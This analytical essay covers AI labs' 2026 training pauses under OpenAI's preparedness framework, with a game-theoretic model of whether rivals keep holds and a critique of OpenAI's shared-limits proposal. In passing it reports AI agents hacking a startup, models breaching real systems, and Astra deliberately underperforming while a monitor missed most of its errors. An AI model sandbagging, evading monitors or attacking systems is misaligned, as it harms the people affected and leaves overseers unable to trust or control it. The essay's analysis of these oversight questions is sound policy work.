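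The biggest uncertainty about safeguards during development concerns the time before 7 August. OpenAI had already been training Astra for some time, and nobody outside the company knows when the first Critical checkpoint appeared or how well OpenAI was protecting it.

### Did the framework cause the pauses?

OpenAI could have acted in line with its framework for reasons other than the framework itself. An obvious one is the Hugging Face attack, which the company discovered less than three weeks before its first announcement about Astra.

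The best evidence for the framework's influence comes from 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards "as required by the company's preparedness framework". Astra played no part in the attack, so OpenAI was restricting it because of its test results. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

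The wider two-week pause in training is harder to attribute to the framework, because OpenAI began the pause after the attack and has linked the two.

OpenAI had already stopped using a model that was not rated Critical. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. Staff were reacting to a problem they had seen, much as they did after the Hugging Face incident.

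Anthropic had already dropped its pause pledge when it found that its models had breached real systems, but it still paused its higher-risk RL environments. Despite having no halt clause, it did roughly what OpenAI did after a similar discovery. This suggests that a serious incident is enough to make a developer pause, whatever its framework contains.

The framework seems to explain why OpenAI restricted Astra and disclosed its test results, while the attack explains the broader pause and much of the new security. OpenAI would presumably have restricted Astra in August even if the attack had not happened, but it would have known less about which controls were weak. Without the framework, it would probably still have paused training in July. It is more doubtful that it would have restricted Astra, since the model had not harmed anyone, and it might never have told the public about the test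 results.

The two causes may also have worked together. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious reading of a few days of tests, and a company that had not just lost control of its agents might have waited for more evidence. A better test of the framework would be a model that looks Critical in a year without incidents.

### When a hold is worth its cost

Amelia Glaese of OpenAI said in August that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Whether a company can stick to that depends partly on money. If it cares only about its own finances, it will keep a hold when

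*C* < *p* × (*F* + *L*)

where *C* is the cost of holding, *p* is the chance that a breach becomes public, *F* is the fine and *L* is the value of the trust the company would lose.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to stop training for six weeks. A developer that breaks the promise gets a better model early and earns an extra $100 million. If its rival is still keeping its promise, it also takes $200 million of the rival's business. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, before any fine or loss of trust.

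| | B holds | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −200, B: +300 |
| **A breaks** | A: +300, B: −200 | A: +100, B: +100 |

Holding costs A $300 million whether or not B holds. If B holds, A gives up a gain of $300 million by holding too. If B breaks, A loses $200 million by holding, when it could have gained $100 million by breaking. B's restraint doesn't make holding cheaper for A because, although it protects A's customers, it also gives A a chance to take B's customers.

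B's choice affects A's because it changes how much A would lose from broken trust. If only A breaks its promise, customers and employees who care about safety can move to B. Suppose A would then lose $800 million if the breach became public. If both break their promises, these people have nowhere better to go, so suppose A would lose only $400 million. Suppose also that a breach has a 50% chance of becoming public and that the fine is $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

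If B holds, A's expected loss from breaking is half of $801 million, or about $400 million. This is more than the $300 million it would gain, so A holds. If B breaks, A's expected loss falls to about $200 million, so A breaks too. The same reasoning applies to B. Both companies do better if both hold, because when both break, each gains $100 million and loses about $200 million.

A can't see whether B is training. With these numbers, A will hold only if it thinks B is at least about 50% likely to be holding. Even a false rumour that a rival has restarted training could therefore end a hold.

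Whether A keeps its promise depends heavily on the chance of discovery. A forbidden release is almost certain to become public, and with a 100% chance of discovery A would keep its promise whatever B did. If a forbidden training run has only a 20% chance of discovery, A's expected loss from breaking its promise is at most $160 million, and A would break it even if B kept its own. The same company could therefore reliably obey release restrictions but disobey training restrictions.

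The fine barely affects the result. At a 50% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, or 200 times the SB 53 maximum, to make A hold even when B breaks. Raising the chance of discovery to 75% would have the same effect, so inspections and embedded assessors may be more effective than larger fines.

The example leaves out accidents, which would make holding more attractive. If skipping the hold adds a 10% chance of an incident that costs A $1.5 billion in lawsuits and lost business, holding saves A another $150 million on average. That would be enough for A to hold alone. The people who run these companies may also care about safety for its own sake.

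### Adding a marginal-risk clause

Now suppose A's framework has a marginal-risk clause like OpenAI's, and A confirms that B has trained without proper safeguards. A can openly lower its own safeguards and resume training without breaking its framework. It pays no fine, and the loss of trust might cost it only $100 million. The clause makes A more likely to follow B, because resuming training leaves A $200 million better off than holding, compared with about $100 million without the clause.

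But the clause also gives B a reason not to break its promise first. If B expects A to notice quickly and follow, it can't count on taking A's customers. B would then gain only $100 million from breaking its promise and would expect to lose at least $200 million, so it keeps the promise and A never has to use the clause.

The threat works only if A can see what B is doing. OpenAI's clause requires A to confirm that B is training, but B might train in secret for months before A could do so. The clause is therefore a weak deterrent to training, though the requirement to confirm does prevent A from using mere suspicion as an excuse.

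Actual companies don't follow the example exactly. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run even though Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic may have lost less than $300 million or valued its reputation more highly. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they evidently didn't panic.

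### Pausing together

If both developers prefer that both hold, they could try to agree to do so. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume once they meet agreed safety conditions.

This would help with the problem in the example, because each developer would have a reason to expect the others to keep to their restrictions. It would have been useful in July 2026, since other companies were probably running cyber evaluations with similar weaknesses.

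The scheme would be hardest on companies that are behind. A developer whose own models had passed every test would have to stop because a competitor's had failed, just when it had its best chance to catch up. The leader would have to tell its rivals about a serious problem. Developers would also have to agree on which work is "related", and competition authorities might object to rivals jointly holding back products. The scheme would still need verification, because a company could announce that it had joined a pause and quietly keep training.

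### OpenAI's call for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed two principles for the whole industry. Developers should limit how far superintelligence can surpass people, and adjust that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They should also show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It cited its September pause, which it said significantly hurt its competitive position.

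A faces the same difficulty in the example, and shared standards are a reasonable response. But a standard helps only if A can tell whether B is following it, and OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what A would need to check this.

OpenAI doesn't give a value for the first threshold. It would define the thresholds by perplexity together with other evaluations. It published its own scores as a first step, but outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom.

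OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor a model, but it doesn't specify how much bad behaviour a monitor has to catch. In OpenAI's experiment on secret underperformance, the monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors. Requiring the monitor to catch 90% of them would have stopped work beyond Astra, while requiring it to catch 10% might have allowed that work.

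The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants developers to apply the standards consistently but accepts that interpreting them will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". If each company makes that judgement for itself, the proposal would in effect extend OpenAI's own framework, which also uses the word "sufficient", to the whole industry.

OpenAI also asked every leading developer to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. Any company could agree to this without changing its plans, because no company thinks it is surrendering control. A commitment to stop at a particular perplexity score until an outside body had tested the monitors would be much harder to agree to, but also much more useful.

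The proposal is only a few paragraphs long, so it may be unfair to expect all the details. Companies should also negotiate the missing parts together, and a number chosen by OpenAI alone might suit its own models. Still, OpenAI could have suggested a starting value, or promised to follow one by itself for a few months.

### How other developers have responded

Anthropic had published its own plan a few hours earlier and wants government enforcement. UA.News quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". An agency could inspect every company and punish those that cheat, which would solve the problem of trust better than an agreement between rivals. Until such a law exists, Anthropic is relying on the same kind of voluntary promise as OpenAI.

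In June Anthropic had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. The pretraining delay doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it is a more valuable signal.

Microsoft has adopted the measuring part of the idea by reporting its own comparable perplexity score. It doesn't appear to have offered to stop at a particular score, which would be a much bigger commitment than agreeing on a measurement.

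Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have publicly answered OpenAI's proposal. Google's silence matters most because it has been releasing models so quickly. Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". If Google didn't join a shared limit, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in A's position when B is still training, and with the numbers above, neither would keep to the limit for long.
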